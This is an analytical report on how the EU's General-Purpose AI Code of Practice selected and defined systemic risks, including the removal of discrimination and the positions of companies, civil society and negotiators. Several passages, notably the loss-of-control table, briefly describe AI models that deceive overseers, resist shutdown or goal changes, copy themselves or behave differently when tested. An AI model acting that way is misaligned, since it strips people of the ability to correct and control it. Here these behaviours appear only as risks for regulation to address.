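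In the final text, the conditions from Article 3(65) are "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk. They include one that the chairs had left out of their considerations in December, that an impact can spread at scale across the value chain. The tests about speed, knock-on effects, reversibility and small numbers of actors became "contributing characteristics", along with two new tests: whether a risk increases with a model's capabilities, and whether it increases with the model's reach.

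Assessability, established practice and coverage are no longer tests. Coverage is still partly reflected in the sentence introducing the four specified risks, which states that the list takes account of "international approaches". That sentence refers to Article 56 and recital 110 but does not name the four documents from December.

Applying the December tests to discrimination and loss of control shows how much this selection mattered. The chairs published no such analysis, so the one below is a reconstruction.

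Discrimination meets the specificity criterion poorly. Older and weaker models also produce biased output, and the second draft attributed the risk to models' propensities, whereas the Act's definition is about capabilities. Better models may still spread bias further, because organisations are more likely to hand important decisions to a model they think highly capable, but this link is indirect. Loss of control depends on capability much more directly, because a model must be able to act autonomously, deceive its overseers or copy itself before it can escape their control in these ways.

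Discrimination and loss of control could both have a significant impact. Discrimination harms a fundamental right and was already a familiar problem when the chairs were writing. For loss of control, they relied more on reasonable foresight, which the Act allows.

Loss of control mostly meets the tests about the nature of the harm better than discrimination does. A model that resisted shutdown might do quick and perhaps permanent damage. People can often appeal against a discriminatory decision or win compensation, though not if they never learn why they were turned down. The two risks are closer on knock-on effects, since the second draft described discriminatory patterns spreading into many downstream systems and a loss of oversight leading to other systemic risks.

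Discrimination does at least as well as loss of control on the practice-oriented tests. Both risks have some international coverage, as recital 110 shows. In March 2025, a civil society letter published by CDT (2025) argued that the third draft's treatment of fundamental rights diverged from the International Scientific Report, one of the chairs' examples of coverage. Developers can partly assess each risk. They can test whether a model treats two otherwise identical job applications differently, but whether an employer breaks the law depends on how it uses the result. They can also test whether a model deceives its overseers, but the model might behave differently outside the test. Discrimination meets the test of established practice because researchers had been testing language models for bias for years. Loss of control passes mainly because work on "aspects" of a risk is enough.

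In March the chairs deleted the tests that gave the strongest case for listing discrimination, and focused the list on specificity, where its case was weakest. It is unclear from the drafts whether they made one change because of the other. They could not have dropped specificity, because it is in the Act. Whether they were right to remove discrimination depends largely on whether "specific to" means that advanced capabilities must create the risk, or only that they must make it much worse. The final text doesn't settle this. It lists specificity as an essential characteristic of a systemic risk, and lists increasing with capability as a contributing one.

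### Did the tests favour risks that developers already tracked?

One objection to relying on "established practice" is that the list will tend to repeat what leading companies already test for. If a risk needs a record of assessment to be listed, a danger that nobody has studied will be left out.

The wording only partly supports this. Work by a university or public institute counted as much as work by a company, and it had to show only that aspects of the risk could be assessed, so a risk that no developer tracked could pass the test. Discrimination had a long research record outside the companies, yet it lost its place on the list in the same draft that abolished the test. A lack of established practice therefore does not explain its exclusion.

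The timing weakens the objection further. All six risks were on the list before the chairs published any test, so the test can't have kept a seventh off the November list unless the chairs were already applying it privately. They may still have borrowed from companies' safety frameworks, some of which were more than a year old by then. In the first draft, the chairs named academic literature, international approaches, other EU codes and the experience of working-group members among their sources. They added "industry best practice" in the second draft and kept it in the third, as published by the European Commission. The addition hints that they were paying more attention to what companies did, but it is weak evidence of where the original six risks came from.

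The objection is stronger for risks that were not on the list. The second draft required signatories to use the same considerations when adding risks of their own. A company that noticed an unfamiliar danger in its model could have left it out, arguing that nobody had yet shown how to assess it. The chairs removed this excuse by deleting the practice-oriented tests. That deletion helped to weaken the case for naming discrimination, but it also made the open-ended search for risks less dependent on what the industry already knew how to measure.

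### What became of the four surviving risks

The names changed little after November, but the descriptions changed a good deal, and not all in one direction.

The definition of the cyber offence risk became narrower. The first draft's wording could have covered a model that was only good at finding software flaws. From December, the risk had to involve capabilities that could enable "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including on critical infrastructure. The final text adds that this includes significantly lowering the barriers for attackers or significantly increasing the damage they can do. Judging whether either change is significant requires a comparison with what attackers could achieve without the model.

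The entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks covered only weapons attacks in the first two drafts. The chairs added accidents in March, and in July they extended the entry to the release and distribution of dangerous materials as well as weapons. The second draft also had a note protecting legitimate research, which the later entries omit.

The main change to the loss-of-control risk was that the drafts dropped the concern about speed. The first draft, in November, listed automated AI research as a separate risk because it could greatly increase the pace of AI development. The December text, under the new heading, still referred to capabilities that could "greatly accelerate" such research. By March the reference to acceleration had gone, and the concern was that models might emerge unpredictably and without adequate safeguards. The final text treats models that autonomously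 create or improve AI as just one of several possible causes of a loss of control. The first draft therefore covered the danger that AI speeds up research so much that governments and companies can't keep up, even if every individual model remains under control. Under the final text, a signatory would have to identify that danger through the open-ended search, where the ability to automate AI research is still a listed source of risk.

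In March, the chairs also changed this risk's title from "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control" because participants had told them that the original was clearer. This is one of the few specific changes to the list that the chairs credited to participants' feedback.

Manipulation was rewritten more than any other risk. The second draft, from December, dropped disinformation and misinformation as separate concerns, along with trust in the media and the homogenisation of knowledge. It kept large-scale manipulation that threatened fundamental rights or democratic values, with election interference as the leading example. MediaLaws' legal commentary, *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, used Romania's election, annulled after accusations of pro-Russian campaigning on TikTok, to show how hard it is to establish that anyone has manipulated a vote. It objected that the draft left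 companies considerable room to decide for themselves whether manipulation had occurred.

The March version focused on individuals. It defined the risk as a "targeted distortion" of people's behaviour that led them to take decisions they would not otherwise have taken and caused significant harm on a large scale. The chairs removed elections from the description and added large-scale fraud and the manipulation of powerful decision-makers. They also added demanding guidance that the risk existed unless a developer could rule out, without reasonable doubt, that its model would enable an AI system to use the kinds of manipulative or deceptive techniques described in the Commission's guidelines on banned practices.

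The final version combines elements of both. It covers the distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour, so a campaign that changed what people thought could count even if nobody acted on it. The manipulation must target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The text again lists democratic processes as something that manipulation could undermine, but it no longer mentions fraud, the altered decision or the guide about ruling the risk out. Unlike the earlier drafts, the final text has no notes on changes, so the reasons for this last revision are unclear.

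Disinformation never returned to the named list, though a disinformation campaign could still qualify as harmful manipulation if it used deception against a large population. A model that spreads falsehoods by accident does not fit that description well, because the distortion must be "strategic". The final appendices instead cover accidental falsehoods by listing "false content" as an example for the open-ended search and producing misinformation as a model propensity.

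### The duty to look further

While the list shrank, the duty to look beyond it became firmer, although it did not do so steadily.

The first draft hardly required signatories to identify risks beyond its list. It stated that they "may identify further systemic risks", considering, for example, major accidents, mass surveillance and large-scale harm to public health, the environment or human agency. The section on risk identification also stated that they "may consider additional risks".

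The second draft was inconsistent about whether signatories had to consider its list of additional risks. Under the taxonomy, they would "commit to considering" these risks, but the commitment on risk identification only "invited" them to draw from the list. That commitment did require them to use the selection criteria as a basis for including other risks. A MediaLaws commentary pointed out that signatories would "commit to treating" the named risks as systemic but would only consider the additional ones. It found the effect of this distinction unclear and hard to reconcile with the place of fundamental rights in the AI Act.

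In the third draft, the operative text on additional risks was much stronger than the language around it. If a signatory could reasonably foresee that its model would pose another systemic risk, the signatory "shall additionally select" that risk, provided it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the heading of the relevant appendix described the other risks as being for "potential consideration", and the chairs' note below it referred to risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

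In response to the softer language, Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* called the result a list of optional risks, and legislators who had negotiated the Act complained in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that protecting rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary". That overstates what the measure said, since "shall" is mandatory wording. The complaint was more reasonable as a prediction of what companies would do, because each company would decide for itself what was foreseeable and specific.

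The third draft also required less of signatories for any risk they added to the four it named. The December draft had required them to define risk tiers, including an unacceptable tier, for every risk they identified. In March, the chairs made tiers mandatory only for the four named risks, citing feedback that tiers might not suit the others.

The final text makes most of this mandatory. Signatories "will identify" systemic risks through a set process of compiling a list of candidates, analysing them and deciding which are systemic. Tiers are again the default for every identified risk. A signatory may use other criteria for a risk outside the four if tiers don't suit it, but must justify them.

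The examples that signatories must draw on also changed between drafts. In December the chairs answered one of their earlier questions by listing child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among the additional risks, and they kept them there. They also added society-wide reliance on a small number of models in December, but had removed it by March, along with human agency. In July they added public mental health and the concentration of power.

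Under the final duty, unlike the first draft's permission, a candidate counts as a systemic risk only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities. A signatory can therefore complete the whole process without adding to the four listed risks. The signatory must draw on non-discrimination, among other examples, when it compiles its candidates, but it could then set discrimination aside because older models discriminate too, which is much the same reasoning the chairs used in March 2025.

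## What companies, civil society and governments asked for

In March 2025 the chairs took discrimination off the list, relying on the condition that a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Companies, campaigners and legislators spent that spring arguing about what this condition means.

The AI Office promised to keep written submissions confidential, so outsiders have seen few of the 1,117 from the first three rounds. Campaign groups often published theirs to win public support. Some trade bodies did too, including ACT (2024), which posted its completed form on the first draft. Much of what outsiders know about the largest developers comes from leaked papers, which critics selected and quoted, and from the German parliament's lobby register. Google's entry there, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler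 Harmonisierung* (2025), lists six papers on the Code that the company sent to German ministries and members of parliament between October 2024 and February 2025. The longest, at 102 pages, went to the economics ministry on 15 January 2025, the day written comments on the second draft closed. The public sample therefore probably overrepresents campaigners' requests relative to companies'.

A survey of participants could correct for this. The AI Office's form on the first draft was close to one because it asked respondents which risks the chairs should add first, but the promise of confidentiality covers those answers too. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl interviewed insiders to look for evidence of corporate influence, but did not state how many they interviewed.

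### Large developers and their trade bodies

Google and Microsoft made the clearest known request from large developers, asking in identical words to move large-scale, illegal discrimination to the optional risks. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, but the passages Corporate Europe Observatory quoted from it don't mention any particular risk.

After the third draft, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German register, asked the chairs to remove harmful manipulation as well. It argued that manipulation depends heavily on how a company sets up the finished system, so a developer can't measure it well in the model alone. A system is the product that a company builds around a model, the trained software, with an interface, filters and a particular group of users. The paper also said that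 manipulation isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and that the AI Act already bans manipulative systems. It proposed keeping manipulation only as something companies would be encouraged to consider.

Another unsigned paper in the register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, had already asked the chairs to limit the Code to measures developers can take at the model level. It did not ask them to add or drop any risks. Most of its complaints were about paperwork, outside testers' access to models, and copyright.

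The industry was probably more concerned about other issues than about the list. Twelve digital trade associations called the third draft an encouraging but insufficient step and complained about reporting duties, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Someone at a non-profit working on AI governance told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to" their resistance on copyright. If so, companies may have accepted parts of the risk list to save their effort for other issues.

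### Open-source developers

Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models and datasets, wanted a much shorter list than the big companies are known to have requested. It first commented on the risks in a post about the first draft, *EU AI Act* (2024). It repeated its concerns in March 2025 in *EU AI Act* (2025), where it argued that cyber offence was by far the most concrete of the four remaining risks and the kind that developers could measure and reduce.

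It objected to each of the others for a different reason. On weapons, it cited a study that found no immediate risk from the language models and biological AI tools of the time. On manipulation, it saw no convincing evidence that better models played a major part in problems such as online misinformation, and it complained that developers could define "harmful" and "manipulation" for themselves. It called loss of control, as the draft defined it, closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. It also distrusted the research the chairs cited on this risk, because most of that research came from companies that profit when people think their models are powerful.

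Hugging Face worried that small developers would struggle to comply. It argued that without scientific agreement on how to test for a risk, no developer can prove that it has tested properly. A rich company can still produce results that look relevant, whereas a small team that publishes its methods and relies on shared research can't. The chairs had answered that the duties would reach only 5 to 15 companies. Hugging Face doubted this, because small teams were increasingly building systems that matched the best. At a minimum, it asked the chairs to move the three risks to the secondary list until the Code's first review, in about two years.

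These were judgements about the models of early 2025, and models have become far more capable since. Even then, the judgements did not settle the legal question, because the Act also covers reasonably foreseeable effects. The point about proof is harder to answer. It applies to large companies too, since a regulator can't easily tell a meaningful test from one that only looks relevant.

### Rights and media groups

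CDT, the digital-rights group, shared some of Hugging Face's doubts but drew a different conclusion. In its comments on the first draft, CDT argued there was little clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger of cyber-attacks or weapons beyond what existing technology already allowed. It called the chairs' priorities "backwards" because they put speculative risks ahead of harms that models were already causing. It wanted the chairs to reorder the list by strength of evidence or state that the order meant nothing.

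CDT made three requests about the contents of the list:

- **Discrimination.** The entry should cover bias in any highly consequential decision. CDT feared that "large-scale" would lead companies to neglect small minorities, and that "illegal" would exclude unfair treatment on grounds such as poverty, which EU equality law does not fully cover.
- **Sexual-abuse imagery.** The chairs should add child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Researchers had found abuse images in training data, and the established detection methods work by recognising known images, so they do little against newly generated ones.
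- **Privacy and mass surveillance.** Models can reproduce personal data from their training, and CDT cited research that found they memorise more of it as they get larger.

CDT also asked the chairs to narrow several entries to protect free expression. It pointed out that research towards a vaccine can resemble research towards a weapon, that every political campaign tries to persuade, and that people disagree about what counts as disinformation. Other groups were much more worried about disinformation. In *AI and the Right to Information* (2024), published before the drafting began, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) called for comprehensive rules to stop AI from becoming a weapon of massive disinformation.

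The longest list of additions came from ALLAI (2024), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI. It proposed seven:

- loss of jobs and skills
- concentration on a few similar models
- environmental damage
- large-scale unfair competition
- providers that become too big to fail
- loss of human agency
- broad harm to any fundamental right

ALLAI explained the danger of concentration in the most detail. It argued that if more decisions come to rely on fewer models, one model's errors and biases spread to many products and could permanently disadvantage the people affected.

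After the third draft, many groups stopped proposing additions and tried to reverse the demotion of fundamental rights. CAIDP, a policy group that had taken part in three of the four working groups, objected that the chairs had downgraded the assessment of discrimination, privacy violations and threats to democracy. WITNESS (2025), which helps people use video to document human-rights abuses, wanted a standard assessment method instead of letting each company choose its own. Authors, performers and other rights-holders rejected the whole draft in the *Joint statement on the third draft*, but they objected to its treatment of copyright, not to the list.

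### AI safety researchers

Every draft named weapons and loss of control, so people who worried mainly about those risks had less reason to campaign and made few public requests about the list.

Some groups that work on the dangers of advanced AI publicly supported a longer list. The Future Society and Pour Demain signed *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to the Commission about fundamental rights and the protection of children. Its sixteen signatories, some of them individuals, also included CDT, Article 19 and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The letter suggests that groups concerned about extreme risks did not necessarily want to leave discrimination out, although two organisations are too few to represent the whole field.

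### The case for a list specific to frontier models

The argument for a narrow list starts from the strict reading of "specific to", which excludes harms that older, weaker models could cause just as easily. Weapons, cyber offence and loss of control fit this reading well because a more capable model can give an attacker more help or escape supervision more easily.

Another reason for it is practical. The chairs expected the duties to reach only a few companies, and rules for those companies work best against dangers that only their models create. If hundreds of other models also produce biased text or abusive images, testing the few most advanced ones would leave much of the problem untouched. The unsigned paper on the third draft added that developers have limited resources for managing risk and that the Code should not spread them over tests of doubtful value.

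The civil society letter describes two further arguments for the third draft. One was that risks to rights and to children arise more clearly in finished products, whose makers are better placed to deal with them. For the other, the letter quotes an explainer that the chairs published with the draft, in which they said they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using a kind of safety framework that "many companies are already using".

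This is some of the best evidence that the Code resembles companies' own frameworks partly by design. The letter's signatories replied that ease of compliance was the wrong test. They examined the industry frameworks that the explainer mentioned and found that only one meaningfully addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material. If the chairs modelled the Code on existing frameworks, they were likely to leave out the same things.

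The weak point of the narrow reading is that its supporters disagreed about which risks it includes. The chairs ended up with four, the unsigned paper used the same condition to argue for three, and Hugging Face, which asked for evidence and reliable tests, would have kept one.

### The case for naming rights and society

On 25 March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. They included Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states during Spain's presidency of the EU Council. Fortune (2025) published their letter in full.

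The negotiators argued that the chairs had confused the question of which models the duties cover with the question of which risks providers must assess. They said that capability helps decide whether a model is covered, but that the provider of a covered model must assess every systemic risk it poses, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. They compared this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires large enough platforms to assess a broad set of risks. They warned that a provider with extreme political views could otherwise use its model to interfere in elections or restrict information, and urged Virkkunen to reject any code that failed to protect against such dangers.

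The letter is good evidence of what the negotiators meant to achieve. But its reading of the law is seriously incomplete, because it quotes the part of the definition about fundamental rights without addressing the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". Those words are in the definition of a systemic risk as well as in the rules about which models to cover.

In its comments on the third draft, CDT objected that the chairs had read the phrase as requiring a strict causal link between an advanced capability and a harm. It argued that this reading made little sense alongside the rest of the Act, under which systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Providers must also report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Commission may replace technical standards that neglect such rights, so CDT found it "perplexing"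 that a code could neglect them and still be acceptable.

The Commission's power to designate a model for its impact supports CDT's view. In Tech Policy Press, two participants in the drafting and a former aide to Benifei gave the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to DeepSeek, R1 fell below the computing threshold, but the Commission could still designate it for its number of users. Under the strictest reading, a model designated for its reach alone might have no systemic risks to assess, and lawmakers seem unlikely to have wanted that.

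CDT also argued that discrimination would belong on the list even under the narrow reading. It cited research finding that larger models can be more prejudiced against people who use African-American English, even as they get better at understanding it. The finding that larger models memorise more of their training data could support the same argument for privacy. Both findings weaken the assumption that these harms are unrelated to capability. But they don't show that only the most capable models cause the harms, so a supporter of the narrow reading could reply that the risks grow with capability without being specific to those models.

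The two sides also disagreed about whether the other laws that the chairs had cited fill the gap. CDT went through them one by one:

| Law | Why CDT thought it insufficient |
|---|---|
| The AI Act's rules for systems | A product built on a risky model may fall outside the high-risk category. Even inside it, the maker of the product may be unable to correct a fault in the model. |
| Data protection law | Regulators were still working out case by case how it applies to models. |
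| Digital Services Act | Its risk assessments bind only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. |
| Digital Markets Act | It covers only designated "gatekeepers", and doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. |

This is the most convincing part of CDT's case, because it shows that a developer could comply with all of these laws without ever testing its model for bias. It doesn't prove that the Code should fill this gap, because a gap in the law doesn't necessarily give the Code's drafters the power to fill it.

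The case from international practice is more mixed. As an article in Tech Policy Press pointed out, lawmakers took recital 110 almost entirely from the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, which mentions bias, privacy and disinformation. But in the passage the article quoted, organisations commit only to "devote attention to" such risks. A company could do that without the measurable tiers and release decisions that the EU Code requires for its named risks.

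The third draft also required companies to select any other risk that was foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities, a duty its supporters could cite in its favour. CDT argued that repeating the condition there would encourage companies to avoid looking at rights at all. Outside assessors would not catch the omission, because they only had to examine the risks the company had identified.

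### The participant who walked out

Reporters Without Borders left the process on 2 April 2025, three days after written comments on the third draft closed. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations* reported that the group blamed "the absence of safeguards for the right to information" and the technology industry's overwhelming influence, and condemned the disregard for the dangers of deepfakes and massive disinformation. The protest was therefore partly about the list of systemic risks, from which the chairs had removed disinformation as a named concern the previous December.

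Other groups shared the complaint but stayed. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that taking part let the organisers "rubber stamp" the result, but feared the minimum standards would fall further if they left. The lack of a wider walkout is therefore poor evidence that those who stayed were content.

### Pressure from Washington

The US government opposed the Code as a whole, and no public report links the government to a particular risk on the list. In late April 2025, Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025) reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments in the preceding weeks. The letter is not public, but people who knew of it said the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and asked the EU to pause the entire AI Act until it had dealt with American concerns. The Commission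 confirmed only that it had received the letter.

The chairs had published the list of four risks, without discrimination, on 11 March. A letter from the weeks before Bloomberg's report on 26 April is therefore unlikely to explain the removal. Earlier pressure fits the dates better. In February, Vice President JD Vance attacked European technology rules at a summit in Paris, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs on countries that taxed or fined American technology companies. That month, MediaLaws cited an expert working on the third draft who expected growing political pressure to weaken or even eliminate the AI Act.

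Benifei told Fortune that he thought there was pressure from the United States, and that it would be naive to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration. His opinion is informed, but he offered no evidence that the pressure had changed the list. Virkkunen had insisted that the EU applied its technology rules consistently to companies from every country. Europeans also had their own reasons to want a less demanding Code. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, someone at the civil society workshop on 24 March argued for reducing the demands on companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation.

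### Which requests the chairs met

The dates allow some requests to be compared with the next version of the text.

| Who asked | Request | Draft they were commenting on | What the chairs did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Widen discrimination | First | Kept both "large-scale" and "illegal" |
| CDT | Name sexual-abuse imagery | First | Put it on the secondary list |
| CDT | Protect research and free expression | First | Added a note on legitimate research and excluded lawful expression from the discrimination entry |
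| ALLAI | Name concentration on a few models | First | Put reliance on a small number of models on the secondary list, then removed it in March |
| Google and Microsoft | Make discrimination optional | Second | Did so |
| Unsigned industry paper | Remove harmful manipulation | Third | Kept it |
| Hugging Face | Move three of the four risks to the secondary list | Third | Kept all four |
| Negotiators and civil society | Make rights risks mandatory | Third | Left them off the named list, but strengthened the duty to look for other risks |

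Several of these matches don't prove that the respondents influenced the list. The AI Office had asked in its form how the list should treat sexual-abuse imagery, so the chairs were considering it before CDT replied. Two of ALLAI's seven proposals, environmental damage and loss of human agency, were already examples in the first draft. The companies' identical wording makes their success on discrimination more striking, but the chairs gave a legal reason for the change that they could have reached on their own.

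There is better evidence that the negotiators' letter influenced the final text. Benifei and other negotiators met the AI Office's experts on the day they sent it, and he came away believing there was "space for improvement". Two days later, Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs, told Fortune that the letter was strong on the law's scope, and welcomed its suggestions for the wording. The final text dropped the label "for potential consideration" and made searching for other risks a firm duty. But many civil society groups had asked for much the same thing, and the chairs did not explain their final revisions.

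ALLAI regarded the outcome as a success for its campaign. In *GPAI Code of Practice*, it welcomed the end of the distinction between "selected" and "other" risks and wrote that the Code no longer treated fundamental rights as secondary. That claim is too generous, because signatories may still decide that a risk to rights isn't systemic, which they can't do with the four named risks. It also concluded that the final text reflected few perspectives from outside industry and largely formalised what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing.

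The requests that the chairs refused are more informative than those that match the text, because a refused request clearly did not determine what the text says. The chairs kept manipulation despite an industry request to remove it, and kept weapons and loss of control despite objections from both Hugging Face and CDT. Companies may have helped shorten the list, but they did not get everything they are known to have asked for.

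## How the final text tells developers to identify risks

Under Commitment 2 of the final Code, signatories always include the four specified risks among each model's systemic risks, and they run the open-ended search for others. A signatory may therefore conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, but it may not conclude this about cyber offence, which is one of the four. Signatories then write scenarios for every systemic risk they have identified.

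In the final text, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, identifying risks is the first step in a cycle. The signatory then analyses each risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the signatory adds safeguards and starts again with identification. It must complete this cycle before placing a model on the market, and repeat it if something seriously weakens its case for release, such as a serious incident or access to new tools. For its most capable models, it must also repeat the cycle at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the models have not changed. A company that leaves out a risk may therefore have to reconsider it within six months.

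### The four risks every signatory must assess

Measure 2.1 requires signatories to include the four risks in Appendix 1.4 without first testing them against the Act's definition. The appendix describes each risk's central danger and gives some detail on how it could arise or what it could damage.

| Risk | Central danger | Further detail |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | A model enables attacks or accidents of these kinds | It significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly raises the harm they could do, at any stage from designing, developing or acquiring weapons or materials to distributing, releasing or using them |
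| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct a model, modify it or shut it down | Possible causes are deception, power-seeking, resistance to changes in its goals, misalignment with human values or intent, reasoning about itself, copying or improving itself, and creating or improving other AI autonomously |
| Cyber offence | A model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure | It significantly lowers the barriers for attackers or significantly raises their impact, for example by finding flaws automatically, writing code to exploit them, helping to run operations or multiplying attacks |
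| Harmful manipulation | A model enables someone to distort, strategically, what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do, by persuading, deceiving or personally targeting them | It significantly improves these abilities, particularly over several turns of conversation and where people don't know about the influence or can't reasonably detect it. This could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights, including through exploitation based on protected characteristics |

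The chapter's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum list that can be extended. A signatory assessing the weapons risk must therefore consider help for malicious actors, and also accidents, which the entry covers too. Companies have more freedom in interpreting "significantly", which appears in three of the four entries, because the Code gives no figure for how much easier an attack must become. Each company has to choose a comparison, such as what the same attacker could do with a search engine.

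These duties apply even if a model isn't dangerous. For a model with little capability in biology, the company must still write a scenario for a biological attack, assess the model and explain why the risk is acceptable. Good evidence may make that easy, but the company can't avoid the work by arguing that the risk isn't systemic.

A provider's duties under the Code depend on whether the AI Act covers its model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, an AI model that generates proteins, meets or exceeds many of the Act's criteria for systemic risk. But the Act's rules apply only to models with "significant generality", and it is unclear whether a model trained on biology instead of human language has it. If it doesn't, the provider of a specialised biological model has no duty under the Code to assess biological risk, even though the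 provider of a leading chatbot does.

### The search for other risks

The open-ended search starts from the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The appendix adds examples that signatories "will draw upon". These include risks to rights such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination; risks to public mental health, economic security, the environment, the welfare of non-humans and democratic processes; and risks of major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, concentration of power, and illegal or false content. The wording requires signatories to use these examples, but probably not to put every one on their own lists.

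While compiling the list, the company must take three kinds of information into account:

- General research that is not about one particular model, which can come from scientific literature, incident databases, forecasts, or interviews with experts and members of the public.
- Information about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses.
- Relevant information from the AI Office, its scientific panel, or other bodies that the Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the international network of AI safety institutes.

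The last of these lets the AI Office draw attention to a new risk without amending the Code. If the Office published a warning, signatories would have to consider it, but they could still decide the risk wasn't systemic.

The company then analyses the nature of each candidate. Appendix 1.2 makes the Act's three conditions essential: specificity to high-impact capabilities, a significant impact on the Union market and the ability to spread at scale. Six contributing characteristics also inform the decision:

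- The risk grows as models become more capable, or may emerge only in the most capable ones.
- The risk grows with the model's reach.
- Harm can arrive quickly, perhaps faster than safeguards can respond.
- The risk can trigger chain reactions or other systemic risks.
- The effects are permanent, or take extraordinary effort, resources or time to undo.
- A small number of people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

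The Code does not state how many of these six a risk needs. Strictly, a risk needs none of them, because the glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, and the Act's definition of systemic risk contains only the three essential conditions. The six are most likely to matter in borderline cases.

The company must also analyse where each risk comes from. Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources and allows for others. Fourteen are capabilities, such as working autonomously, planning over long periods, using tools and controlling physical systems. Ten are propensities, such as discriminatory bias, disregard for the law, collusion with other AI systems, and "hallucination" (presenting false information as fact). The other 13 concern the model's release and surroundings, including its number of users, the level of human oversight and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

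Appendix 1.4 connects some of these sources to a specified risk, such as deception and power-seeking to loss of control, but the Code does not explicitly map the sources to all four risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of AI tests, therefore had a team of experts work out the links. They traced cyber offence to knowledge of software flaws and how to exploit them, and loss of control to misalignment, potentially combined with a drive for power or self-preservation. Other experts could draw different links, so two signatories might assess the same risk by looking for different sources.

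Finally, the company decides which candidates are systemic. The Code gives no scoring system for this decision.

### From risks to scenarios

Measure 2.2 requires signatories to write "appropriate" scenarios for each identified risk, and each signatory decides how many to write and in how much detail. A scenario describes one way the risk could happen. For cyber offence, a scenario might describe a criminal group that uses the model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, writes code to exploit it and demands a ransom.

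Several later steps depend on the choice of scenarios. Signatories must build on these scenarios when they model how a risk might unfold. When they test a model, they must be able to draw out its abilities at least as well as the attackers in the relevant scenario could. A scenario about a lone amateur could therefore justify a less demanding test than one about a well-funded team, although the Code separately requires state-of-the-art methods. Signatories may also do less work on a model that is no riskier than one they have already assessed, but only if they foresee no materially different scenario for the new one.

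### A worked example: harm to public mental health

Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose model in a chat app. The model remembers past conversations and is much better than its predecessors at long, personal exchanges. Staff worry that some users will become dependent on it, or that it will encourage delusions or thoughts of self-harm.

The company begins by listing candidate risks. It must at least consider public mental health, which Appendix 1.1 gives as an example. It could leave this risk off the list if the harm could not plausibly arise from its model, but that would be hard to argue for a personal chat app. To learn more, the company could interview psychologists, survey users and study complaints about similar models. Its own incident reports may also contain evidence. Signatories must tell the AI Office about serious harm to someone's mental health within 15 days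 of learning that their model was involved, and about a death within 10 days.

Next, the company analyses the risk. Possible sources include the model's ability to persuade, its false statements and its number of users. Some of the contributing characteristics fit this risk better than others. The harm grows with the number of users, and probably with the model's skill in conversation. It is irreversible if someone dies. But it usually develops slowly, and it comes from many separate conversations, so a few people or events are unlikely to cause most of it.

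Two of the three essential conditions are fairly easy to meet, because the Act's definition expressly mentions negative effects on public health and the harm could spread if other firms built companion apps on the model. The company's best chance of lawfully dropping the risk is under the remaining condition, which requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish three ways to read this condition, which lead to different results for mental health:

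- Only the most advanced models pose this category of risk. Older chatbots can also harm their users' mental health, so the company drops the risk.
- The most advanced models make the risk significantly greater. The company has to compare its model with less advanced ones.
- The risk comes from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if older models have it too. Fluent conversation is such a capability, so the company keeps the risk.

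Hacker and colleagues would like a more open definition, but they conclude that the second reading prevails. It fits Article 3(2), which defines risk by probability and severity, and recital 110, which states that systemic risks increase with capabilities. The first reading would exclude too much, including cyber-attacks and bioterrorism, which older models can also support. The third conflicts with the Commission's guidelines, which treat high-impact capabilities as more than generic skills such as producing text.

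Under the second reading, a company may drop a risk that still harms many people. Suppose, using invented figures, that an older model has 50 million users and seriously harms one in every 100,000 of them each year, or 500 people. If the new model has the same rate of harm and the same number of users, it also harms 500 people a year, but the company may drop the risk because it has not increased. If the new model harms one user in 20,000, the total rises to 2,500, and the company would struggle to justify dropping the risk.

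A harder case is a model that is no more harmful per user but is so much better that it attracts 150 million people and harms 1,500 of them. It is unclear from the text whether to attribute the increase in harm to the model's capabilities or only to its popularity. Hacker and colleagues count wider use as a reason to treat discrimination as systemic, and the same argument would apply here.

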